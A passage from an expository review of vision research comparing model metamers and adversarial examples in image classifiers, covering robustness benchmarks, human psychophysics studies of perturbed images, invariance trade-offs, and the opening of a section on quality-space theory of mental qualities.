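where μ is the average score, r_F describes how well F's metamers transfer in general, and c_G describes how well G's predictions survive other families' metamers. R_FG is whatever remains for that pair. In one person's hV4, for example, metamers from the VGG family preserved other families' predictions relatively well, but other families' metamers did not preserve VGG's predictions. The MobileNet family showed the reverse pattern.

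The pattern of scores was stable. When the researchers evaluated the same metamers with models fitted to another person's brain, the scores for the pairs of families had an average correlation of 0.87 with the original scores. The general tendencies also helped to predict transfer for new photographs, reducing the mean squared error from 0.085 to 0.060. Adding terms for particular pairs reduced it to 0.056. About two thirds of the original error remained, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on the photograph as well as on the two families.

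The differences between model families may not come from their designs alone. Some families contained a single network and others as many as 15, so their metamers had to work for different numbers of models. Every search also stopped after 800 steps, and some families may be harder to match in that many steps. Ono and colleagues matched predicted brain responses instead of the networks' own late-stage activations, and no people viewed the metamers. The study shows that model families differ systematically in which images they treat as the same, but not which family comes closest to human perception.

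## Adversarial examples: differences that networks register and people miss

An adversarial search looks for a small change to an image that alters a network's decision, whereas a metamer search changes the image as much as it needs to while keeping the network's activations the same. Tausani and colleagues turned their Stretch-and-Squeeze method into an adversarial search by swapping its two aims.

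### The search

Let f be a trained classifier, x an image, y its correct label and d a change to the image. The search tries to solve

maximize L(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

where L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and e is a limit on the size of the change. The usual method computes the gradient of the loss, moves the pixel values in the direction that raises it, pulls back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. To obtain a particular wrong label, researchers minimize the loss for that label instead.

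As in adversarial training, the limit can apply to the total length of the change (L2) or to each value separately (L∞). An L∞ limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4 of the 255 steps between black and white.

According to Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues then explained them by the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In a typical case from *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a perturbation with an L∞ limit of 0.015 caused a network to label a photograph of a llama "Komodo lizard" with 99.63% confidence.

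### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes the score

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

and labels an image "bear" if s is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a bear scores 3. Now lower every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. (Ignore values that are already at 0 or 1.)

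Each of these changes lowers the score by only about 0.00004. But all 150,528 push in the same direction, so together they lower it by

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9

The new score is −2.9 and the label is "truck", although no value has moved by more than one brightness step.

If the direction of each change were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015 (√150,528 × 0.01/255). The aligned change is 388 times as effective as noise of the same size, so a classifier that tolerates noise can still be very sensitive to a well-chosen change. This ratio increases with image size, because aligned effects grow in proportion to the number of values in the image, while random effects grow only with the square root of that number.

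Over short distances, many trained networks are roughly linear, with the gradient in place of the weights. Recomputing the gradient and repeating the step accounts for the remaining curvature.

### How well the best classifiers resist

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change each one within the limit. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly without any attack. Ordinary image classifiers usually have robust accuracy close to zero at a limit of 4/255, so the networks that do well have all had adversarial training.

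Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong examples. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
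| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even for Swin-L, the attack succeeded on about 22% of the photographs that the network had originally labelled correctly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with ordinary ones. The top ImageNet entry had a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 91.0% on clean images. On average, the robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and the leaderboard is probably missing at least one stronger result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, using a very large vision transformer and a huge collection of web images.

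Robust accuracy can also be too optimistic, since a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. In RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255. A stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, below another network's 73.71%. The top ImageNet entry uses the same defensive technique, so its score may also be a little too high.

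### Feature adversaries

An ordinary adversarial example only has to change the network's decision. In 2015 Sara Sabour and colleagues described a more demanding kind, now often called a feature adversary, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. It starts with two photographs, a source s and a guide g. The search looks for an image x that solves

minimize ‖fₗ(x) − fₗ(g)‖ subject to ‖x − s‖ ≤ e

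where fₗ gives the activations at stage l, as before. The result stays close to the source in its pixels but approaches the guide in its activations. If the source is a truck and the guide is a bear, people see a truck, while the network responds at that stage much as it does to the bear.

For example, suppose a stage has a single unit that computes x₁ + 100x₂, and the network outputs "bear" if the result is above 0.5 and "truck" otherwise.

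| Input | Distance from the source | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | truck |
| Guide (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | bear |
| Feature adversary (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1 | bear |

If people cannot see a difference as small as 0.01, the last input looks the same as the source. It is an adversarial example of the source, because a tiny change has altered the network's decision. It is also a model metamer of the guide, because the two inputs differ physically but produce the same activation. The guide's discrimination class is the line x₁ + 100x₂ = 1, which passes within 0.01 of the source.

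In the notation of the recognition experiments, a feature adversary belongs to both Cₗ(g), the network's class for the guide, and R(s), the images that people put in the same category as the source. People put the truck and the bear in different categories, so the image is outside R(g) and fails the recognition test as a metamer of the bear. Metamers that fail this test do not always look like noise. This one looks like a truck because the search starts from a truck and must stay near it.

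On real networks the match is approximate, so a feature adversary would have to pass the same tests of closeness as any other metamer.

### Real patterns or accidents of training?

The weights in the linear example might be arbitrary, or they might reflect real patterns in photographs. In the second case, each pixel could carry a little information about whether a picture shows a bear, too little for a person to notice but useful when a classifier combines thousands of pixels.

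Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for the second possibility in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the correct label of a natural image but that a very small change to the image can reverse. Training rewards a network for using these patterns because they improve its accuracy, even if people don't use them.

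In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network on pictures whose labels look wrong. They took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". In one version they chose the new labels at random, so what a picture visibly showed gave no clue to its label. A new network trained only on these pictures still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The faint changes must have contained information that also helps to recognize real cats.

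The journal *Distill* published several replies in the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and from which a new network could not learn anything useful about real images. So at least some adversarial examples result from quirks of a particular trained network. Eric Wallace argued that the main experiment is a special case of learning from a network's errors. A new network can learn a surprising amount from another network's mistaken labels, even without adversarial changes to the images, because those mistakes reflect what the first network has learned.

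Ilyas and colleagues answered that their claim requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which is compatible with Nakkiran's result. Wallace's objection makes it harder to say how much the experiment shows about photographs in particular, but it does not explain the new network's success on real photographs. Adversarial changes are most plausibly a mixture of real patterns and accidents, in proportions that depend on the network and the search.

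*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a more general explanation, a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs will have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on ordinary noise or natural variation. People make such mistakes, so the argument would apply to them too, though their adversarial examples need not be the same as a network's.

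### Three ways of being unable to tell

Researchers often describe adversarial changes as imperceptible, but different tests of this can give different answers.

| What a person does | What failure or no effect means |
|---|---|
| Looks at one image and judges whether someone has altered it | The person has not noticed the change |
| Says what the image shows | The change has not affected the person's category judgment |
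| Compares the original and the changed image over many trials, and has to answer each time | The person cannot discriminate the images |

Studies often test whether people notice that an image has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed people images altered within L∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255, mixed with unaltered ones, and asked whether each had been changed. *SCOOTER* (2025) used a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". A person who doesn't see the original can easily mistake an altered image for an ordinary one, so passing as unaltered is weak evidence that people could not discriminate the image from its original.

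An unchanged category judgment is even weaker evidence that people miss a difference. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) altered up to 14% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, often in conspicuous places. The 349 people they tested overwhelmingly still recognized the original digits, and they concluded that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, later showed 100 such images to 200 people, told them to set aside the original digit, and asked which other digit the machine had labeled it as. In the final sample, 89% of people did better than chance, so they must have seen the changes.

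The strictest test is a forced choice. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), 50 people saw two images in a row and had to detect whether one contained a very faint adversarial change. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had designed these changes to affect neurons in the late visual area IT in monkeys, which were unexpectedly sensitive to such changes. A visual system may therefore register a difference at one stage that an observer cannot report, much as the outputs of some vision-language models did not reflect differences that their encoders preserved.

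Whether two images fall in the same human discrimination class can also depend on where a person looks. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, synthesized images to match originals in the late activations of an adversarially trained network. As the images moved further from the point of gaze, 12 observers became worse at telling them from the originals, and eventually did little better than chance.

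The limit e is also a poor guide to what people notice. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), participants increased ten kinds of change, two of them adversarial, until each became just noticeable. None of the usual norms fitted their settings well. Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary image file to store. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that the best-known adversarial example, a panda that a network labels "gibbon", involves a change of less than one brightness step.

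### Changes that bias people's choices

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes to images shift people's answers in the same direction as networks' answers. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. The changes had an L∞ limit of 32/255, large enough for people to see. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, and chose between two categories such as cat and dog.

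As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the change's size and texture but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the change was not flipped. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that had been changed towards "dog". They chose the category the picture had been changed towards significantly more than half the time.

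Veerabadran and colleagues, who include all seven of the original researchers, appear to describe the same experiment. They report that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial changes than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). Part of this difference may have come from changes that covered important details. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls.

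The team therefore ran new experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. The L∞ limits on the changes ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. About 390 people took part in each experiment. They compared two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category, even if the picture showed something else.

| The two versions of the picture | Choices in the direction networks predict |
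|---|---|
| A cat changed to be more cat-like, and the same cat changed to be less cat-like | 53–55% |
| Another object changed towards "cat", and the same object with that change flipped left to right | 55–57% |
| An object changed towards one wrong category, and the same object changed towards another | 55–57% |

These are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all limits, and cats are only one of the categories used. The last comparison is the most convincing because people could not have produced the result by always choosing the more distorted version. They saw the same pair but answered different questions about it, such as which version looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck, and their choices shifted accordingly.

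At the smallest limit, 2/255, people in that experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. For a choice between two images, signal detection theory gives d′ = √2 z(p), where p is the rate of predicted choices. A rate of 52% corresponds to a d′ of 0.07, compared with 0.95 for the usual JND of 75% correct. The change therefore influenced people reliably as a group but was far too weak for any one person to rely on.

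The 52% rate of predicted choices measures how far people use the difference between the two images in the same way as a network. It sets only a lower bound on how well they can discriminate the images, because a participant might clearly see that the two differ and have no idea which is more like a cat. Although the changes affected people's forced choices, people made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even at a limit of 16/255.

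These results give some support to Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial changes were only accidents of training, they would be unlikely to push people towards the same categories as the networks. However, targeting groups of networks probably favoured patterns that many visual systems share.

### Guessing what the machine answered

In most of Zhou and Firestone's eight experiments, participants saw an adversarial image and guessed which label a machine had given it. The images included abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects. People preferred the network's label for these patterns to a randomly chosen one 74% of the time. When participants matched labels to eight images that looked like television static, 81% did better than chance.

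These results do not show that people saw the objects. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but no one takes it for one. A classifier has to choose a label, so it cannot express this distinction. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020), people's agreement with the networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and alternative labels. Late-stage model metamers seem to offer even fewer clues, since people's errors on them showed no reliable pattern.

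### Changes found with adversarially trained networks

People are much more sensitive to changes designed with an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used several versions of ResNet50 to design changes to photographs, with a maximum L2 distance of 30 from the original. Spread evenly over an image, a change of that size would shift every pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories.

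Random noise of this size hardly affects what people report, and changes designed with a standard network hardly affected it either. When the changes were designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of responses no longer matched the original category. Changes aimed at a particular category led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The direction of a change matters greatly for people as well as for networks, but a standard network is poor at identifying the directions that affect people.

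Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they change people's judgments too. If a changed picture of a dog looks like a frog to both people and the network, it may be more accurate to call it a picture of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem for their own images, but noted that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original category. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes typically had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on a similar network, so some changes between those sizes would still alter the network's answer more often than people's.

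To find disagreements that remained after adversarial training, Reznik and colleagues searched for images that two robust networks would confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. To keep the images fairly natural, they adjusted the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for a total of 1,008 images.

Each network agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images it was used to make. The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks used to make each image always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. But none of the four networks did clearly better than the others. People largely agreed with each other on what the images showed, and the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

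A fairer comparison involved 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks had learned to ignore small changes to photographs, but their boundaries between categories still differed from people's.

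## How excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity are related

Feature adversaries showed that one image can be both an adversarial example of a truck and a model metamer of a bear. Feather and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and unrecognizable metamers are still separate problems, because each depends on a different relation between the inputs that people treat as the same and those that a network treats as the same.

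### Four sets around one photograph

The argument uses four sets of stimuli for each reference stimulus x. As before, D(x) contains the stimuli that people cannot tell apart from x, R(x) contains those that people put in the same category as x, and Cₗ(x) contains the network's metamers at stage l. The new set, K(x), contains every stimulus that the network labels the same as x. Cₗ(x) lies inside K(x) because matching activations lead to the same label.

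A network avoids the two failures if it meets these conditions:

No adversarial examples: D(x) ⊆ K(x)

Recognizable metamers: Cₗ(x) ⊆ R(x)

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the only images are a photograph of a bear, a copy with changes too faint for people to see, a second photograph of a bear, and a patch of static. Four networks could treat them as follows:

| Network | Same activations as the original | Same label as the original | Too sensitive? | Too invariant? |
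|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second bear | Faint copy, second bear | No | No |
| 2 | Second bear | Second bear | Yes | No |
| 3 | Static | Faint copy, second bear, static | No | Yes |
| 4 | Static | Second bear, static | Yes | Yes |

An extreme version of network 3 gives every input the same output. It has no adversarial examples, but all images are metamers of one another.

The independence disappears if the second condition uses labels instead of activations. Suppose a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a truck "bear". The altered photograph then belongs to K(x) for every photograph x that the network labels "bear", although people see no bear in it. Excessive sensitivity around one photograph is therefore also excessive invariance around another, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

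Ignoring part of the input can also cause both errors. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider points in 500 dimensions that lie on an inner sphere of radius 1 or an outer sphere of radius 1.3. A classifier has to tell the spheres apart, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and compares the length of the rest with a threshold, such as 1.15. If a point moves along the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ignored coordinates, the classifier changes its answer, although the correct answer is the same. A point moving along the inner sphere cannot cause this error, because the length the classifier measures never exceeds 1. But if that point moves to the outer sphere by growing only in the ignored coordinates, the classifier keeps its answer, although the correct answer has changed.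 Testing for only one kind of error would miss the mistakes around one of the spheres.

Reducing one failure can worsen the other, depending on how the network changes. Suppose a stage multiplies x₁ by 100 and x₂ by 0.01, exaggerating changes in x₁ and almost erasing changes in x₂. Dividing both multipliers by 100 removes the excessive sensitivity but worsens the excessive invariance, because the stage now multiplies x₂ by only 0.0001. Reducing only the first multiplier avoids this. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, make the general point using the ratio between a stage's largest and smallest responses to changes of equal size. If that ratio stays large, the stage must be very sensitive in some directions, very insensitive in others, or both.

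### Changing an image while its logits stay fixed

The usual metamer search only approximates a match. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues produced exact matches using an invertible network, which can be run backwards from any output to the one input that produces it. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. The classifier uses only a few of them, the logits, which are scores that determine the probability of each label. There are 1,000 logits for ImageNet and ten for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The researchers call the other outputs nuisance variables.

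A network with two inputs shows how this works. Let the logit be u = x₁ + x₂ and the nuisance variable be v = x₁ − x₂. The input (3, 1) gives u = 4 and v = 2, while (1, 5) gives u = 6 and v = −4. To combine the logit of the first input with the nuisance variable of the second, set u = 4 and v = −4 and run the network backwards:

x₁ = (u + v)/2 = 0, x₂ = (u − v)/2 = 4

The result, (0, 4), has exactly the same logit as (3, 1).

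When the researchers did this with photographs, the new image looked like the photograph that had supplied the nuisance variables, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the one that had supplied the logits. The network was about as accurate as standard networks, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet152 gave similar results, though the matches were only approximate. The new images appeared to show entirely different objects from the photographs that had supplied the logits, but the researchers did not test this in a controlled experiment with people.

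The researchers trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If y is the label, z the logits and n the nuisance variables, the information in an image x about its label divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; n | z)

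The last term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables would add for someone who already knew the logits. Cross-entropy rewards a network only for increasing I(y; z). Suppose a single bright pixel reveals which of ten equally common digits an image shows. The label carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information, and logits based on the pixel alone contain all of it. The loss is as low as it can be, so training doesn't push the network to use the digit's shape. Someone can then change the shape from a 3 to an 8, leaving the pixel as it is, without affecting the logits.

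The researchers' alternative, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that predicts the label from the nuisance variables. The network is trained to make this classifier fail, which pushes information about the label out of the nuisance variables and into the logits. Suppose training removes all of that information from the nuisance variables, and altering the images neither restores it nor creates clues to the label that require combining the logits and nuisance variables. The logits must then contain all the information about the label in the altered images.

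With the new loss, changing the nuisance variables of a digit altered its style but not which digit it was. The researchers also trained networks on digits with an extra clue to the label, then removed the clue or made it misleading. These are the error rates on the changed images:

| Extra clue in training | ResNet, usual loss | Invertible network, usual loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
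| Position of one pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of almost 38 percentage points is the difference between an invertible network trained with the new loss and the ResNet. When the same invertible network is trained with and without the new loss, the improvement is 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. The researchers did not report whether the new loss made the network more or less vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

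### When robustness forces a network to be too invariant

Researchers cannot compute D(x), so adversarial training usually uses a simpler set, the images within distance e of the original image x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that no choice of e is safe if distance does not follow human categories. They assume that human judgment determines each input's true label, and that some inputs with a different label from x are closer to x than some inputs with the same label.

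Let x₂ be the closest input to x with a different label, at a distance e*. By assumption, some input x₁ has the same label as x but is further away than x₂. There are two cases:

- If e is at most e*, robustness within e does not constrain the network's answer for x₁. The network may be too sensitive and mislabel it.
- If e is greater than e*, a network that is robust within e must give x₂ the same label as x. It is then too invariant.

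The assumption is easy to satisfy with photographs. The researchers replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise that changes the image by the same distance is practically invisible. They also prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure, one could store a single example of each category and correctly label every new image by its nearest example.

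The researchers tested for excessive invariance by altering MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. An automated attack moved each digit towards a similar-looking training image of another digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

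They used these images to test a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. For at least 87% of test images, no change within the 0.4 limit could make the network give a label other than the original. The network agreed with people on about 60% of the automated attacks (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the hand-made ones, where guessing would give about 10%. The 60% figure is inflated by the many automated attacks that did not change what people saw. The proof of robustness was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed another digit.

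Five other robust networks agreed with people on 8% to 27% of the automated images that had changed category at this limit, compared with 51% for an ordinary network. Agreement also fell as the researchers increased the limit used in adversarial training.

Such networks can still score well on ordinary test images if the training data contain a misleading clue that is hard to disturb. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel don't affect this clue. The dataset contains no 8s edited into 3s, which would expose the network's reliance on it.

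Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off and a partial remedy in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy on adversarial examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its agreement with people on 100 hand-made invariance attacks from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then trained a network on both adversarial examples and invariance attacks, using labels from ten people for the invariance attacks. This network scored 79% on adversarial examples and 71% on invariance attacks.

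The problem also occurs with images other than digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates, from a small study with people, that about 10% of the images made by a standard attack on CIFAR-10 no longer fit their original labels. A network that kept the original labels for those images would be too invariant.

### Adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable

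The metamer experiments seem to contradict this. Feather and colleagues made metamers for five adversarially trained vision networks, and people recognized all five sets significantly better than metamers from the standard versions. Training networks on random changes of the same size did not produce the same benefit, so exposure to distorted images is not enough to explain the improvement.

The results for speech were similar. Adversarial changes to the sound wave improved recognition in four of five comparisons. Changes to the cochleagram helped more, possibly because distances between cochleagrams correspond more closely to differences that people hear.

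If robustness itself were responsible, more robust networks should have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognition of final-stage metamers was 0.73, but this was mostly because adversarially trained networks tended to score higher than the others on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.099). With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate link remains possible. Still, robustness is a poor guide to how recognizable a network's metamers are.

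A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports this. LowpassAlexNet reduces aliasing, an error that occurs when a network keeps only some of its values without smoothing them first. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, and a stage keeps every second value:

| Row of pixels | Every second value | Every second value after averaging neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
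| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, … |

Without smoothing, the stage is too invariant, because its output is the same for the first row of stripes as for solid white. It is also too sensitive, because shifting the stripes by one pixel changes every value it keeps. Smoothing fixes both problems by turning fine stripes grey, much as they look to a person from a distance.

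The other network, VOneAlexNet, begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and its designers added noise to the filters' responses during training. The two networks were equally robust to adversarial changes and more robust than the standard AlexNet. Yet people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's. The improvement was largest at the intermediate stages and small at the final stages.

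Harrington and Deza found that adversarial training can even make metamers hard for people to tell from their originals in peripheral vision. Their observers picked the odd one out of three images shown briefly to the side, or matched an image at the centre of gaze to one of two at the side. Performance on the adversarially trained network's images fell to near chance a little beyond 30 degrees from the point of gaze, but it stayed almost perfect at every distance on images made the same way from a standard ResNet50.

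Performance fell in a similar way for texforms, images made with one of the texture-averaging models of peripheral vision. Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarially trained networks capture some of the same processing. The similarity is partly by design, because they chose the texform settings to match the other images' overall distortion. The contrast with the standard network is stronger evidence, and suggests that adversarial training brings some of a network's metamers inside D(x), at least far from the point of gaze. Close to it, people still easily notice the difference.

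### How training can remove some invariances and add others

These findings are compatible because they concern different sets. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training extends K(x) to nearby images that people put in another category. Feather and colleagues found that after such training, fewer of the metamers they sampled from Cₗ(x) were unrecognizable. Since Cₗ(x) is only part of K(x), K(x) can gain images that people put in another category while Cₗ(x) becomes more like R(x). Tramèr and colleagues note that nothing about a network's internal features follows from their argument, and they cite evidence that robust networks' late activations are harder to match with images from another category.

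Adversarial training may remove invariances by weakening the network's response to faint patterns. In an ordinary network, a metamer search can match the activations for an image of a bear by adding up many faint patterns that mean nothing to people. If the network responds less to these patterns, the search has to build larger structures, which people are more likely to recognize. The same training adds invariances when it teaches the network to ignore a small change that matters, such as the short stroke that turns a 3 into an 8.

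The balance probably depends on the size of the limit. A limit of 0.4 per pixel is about 25 times the limit of 4/255 used for one of the networks in the metamer experiments. Another of those networks had an L2 limit of 3, far below the distance of 19 that turned the goldfinch into a pineapple. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) describes a similar pattern, in which moderate robustness training mainly makes networks less sensitive to changes that produce unnatural images. Too much of this training also makes them insensitive to differences between natural images, often with a sharp drop in accuracy. But on MNIST, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an ordinary network.

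Both effects may occur in a single network. Balasubramanian and colleagues altered a photograph of, say, a goose to bring it closer to a photograph of a terrier while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. They measured how close the final image came to the terrier using LPIPS, the perceptual distance measure described earlier. They also blended the original photograph with pairs of final images and measured the network's average confidence in the original label.

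| Network | LPIPS distance from target | Confidence for original | Average confidence for blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Adversarial training made the search end further from the target for both ResNet50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. But it raised ResNet50's confidence in the blends and lowered DeiT-S's. The conclusion therefore depends on how invariance is measured. It is also unclear whether high confidence in a blend is a mistake, because part of the blend is still a goose and no people judged these images.

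To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train copies of one network with a range of limits, along with random-change controls, and run both tests on each copy. In one test, people would try to recognize metamers from every stage. In the other, researchers would make small edits to the same reference photographs that change what people see, and check whether the network's label changes too. If training removes some invariances and adds others, metamers should become more recognizable while the network misses more of the edits.

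Comparing activations for the original and edited photographs would show where the added invariance arises. Suppose a network gives the edited photograph the original's label. If the late activations for the two images match closely enough to pass the metamer tests, training has made the late features too invariant. If the activations still differ clearly, the late features still encode the edit, and the added invariance arises only in the final decision.

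## How quality-space theory derives mental qualities from discrimination

Quality-space theory uses discrimination as evidence of a perceiver's mental qualities. A person who can tell a crimson patch from a scarlet one must be in a different state when seeing each, and Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, takes this to be a difference in mental quality. On this view, a complete map of the stimuli a person can tell apart would also be a map of the person's mental qualities.

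Many philosophers believe that nobody can describe the redness of an experience objectively, because people can know it only by having it. Rosenthal thinks such qualities seem indescribable only when considered one at a time. Relations between qualities are easy to describe. Orange, for example, resembles red more than it resembles green. Experimenters can also discover such relations without asking anyone to introspect, because they control the stimuli and can repeat the test.

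### From a map of stimuli to a map of qualities

Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. To discriminate two stimuli, a subject must be capable of two different types of perceptual state, one for each stimulus.
2. In conscious perception, these states differ in their mental qualities.
3. Mental qualities are therefore the properties of perceptual states that enable a subject to discriminate stimuli, and a map of the discriminations is also a map of the qualities.

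Researchers map the stimuli by which ones the subject can discriminate, then infer the mental qualities as the best explanation of how the subject can tell those stimuli apart. Because they infer the map of qualities from the map of stimuli, they don't have to compare the two to check that they agree.

Clark supports the first step by treating perception as a channel that carries information from the sense organs to behaviour. As in a feedforward network, later states cannot reliably recover a difference that an earlier state has lost. A person whose colour discriminations vary along three independent dimensions must therefore have internal states that vary along at least three.

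Rosenthal builds his map from just-noticeable differences (JNDs). One could start with any colour, find its nearest distinguishable neighbours in every direction, then find theirs, and stop wherever a further change would make the stimulus imperceptible. The same procedure separates the senses, because a sound and a colour remain distinguishable however one changes them, so no chain of JNDs connects them.

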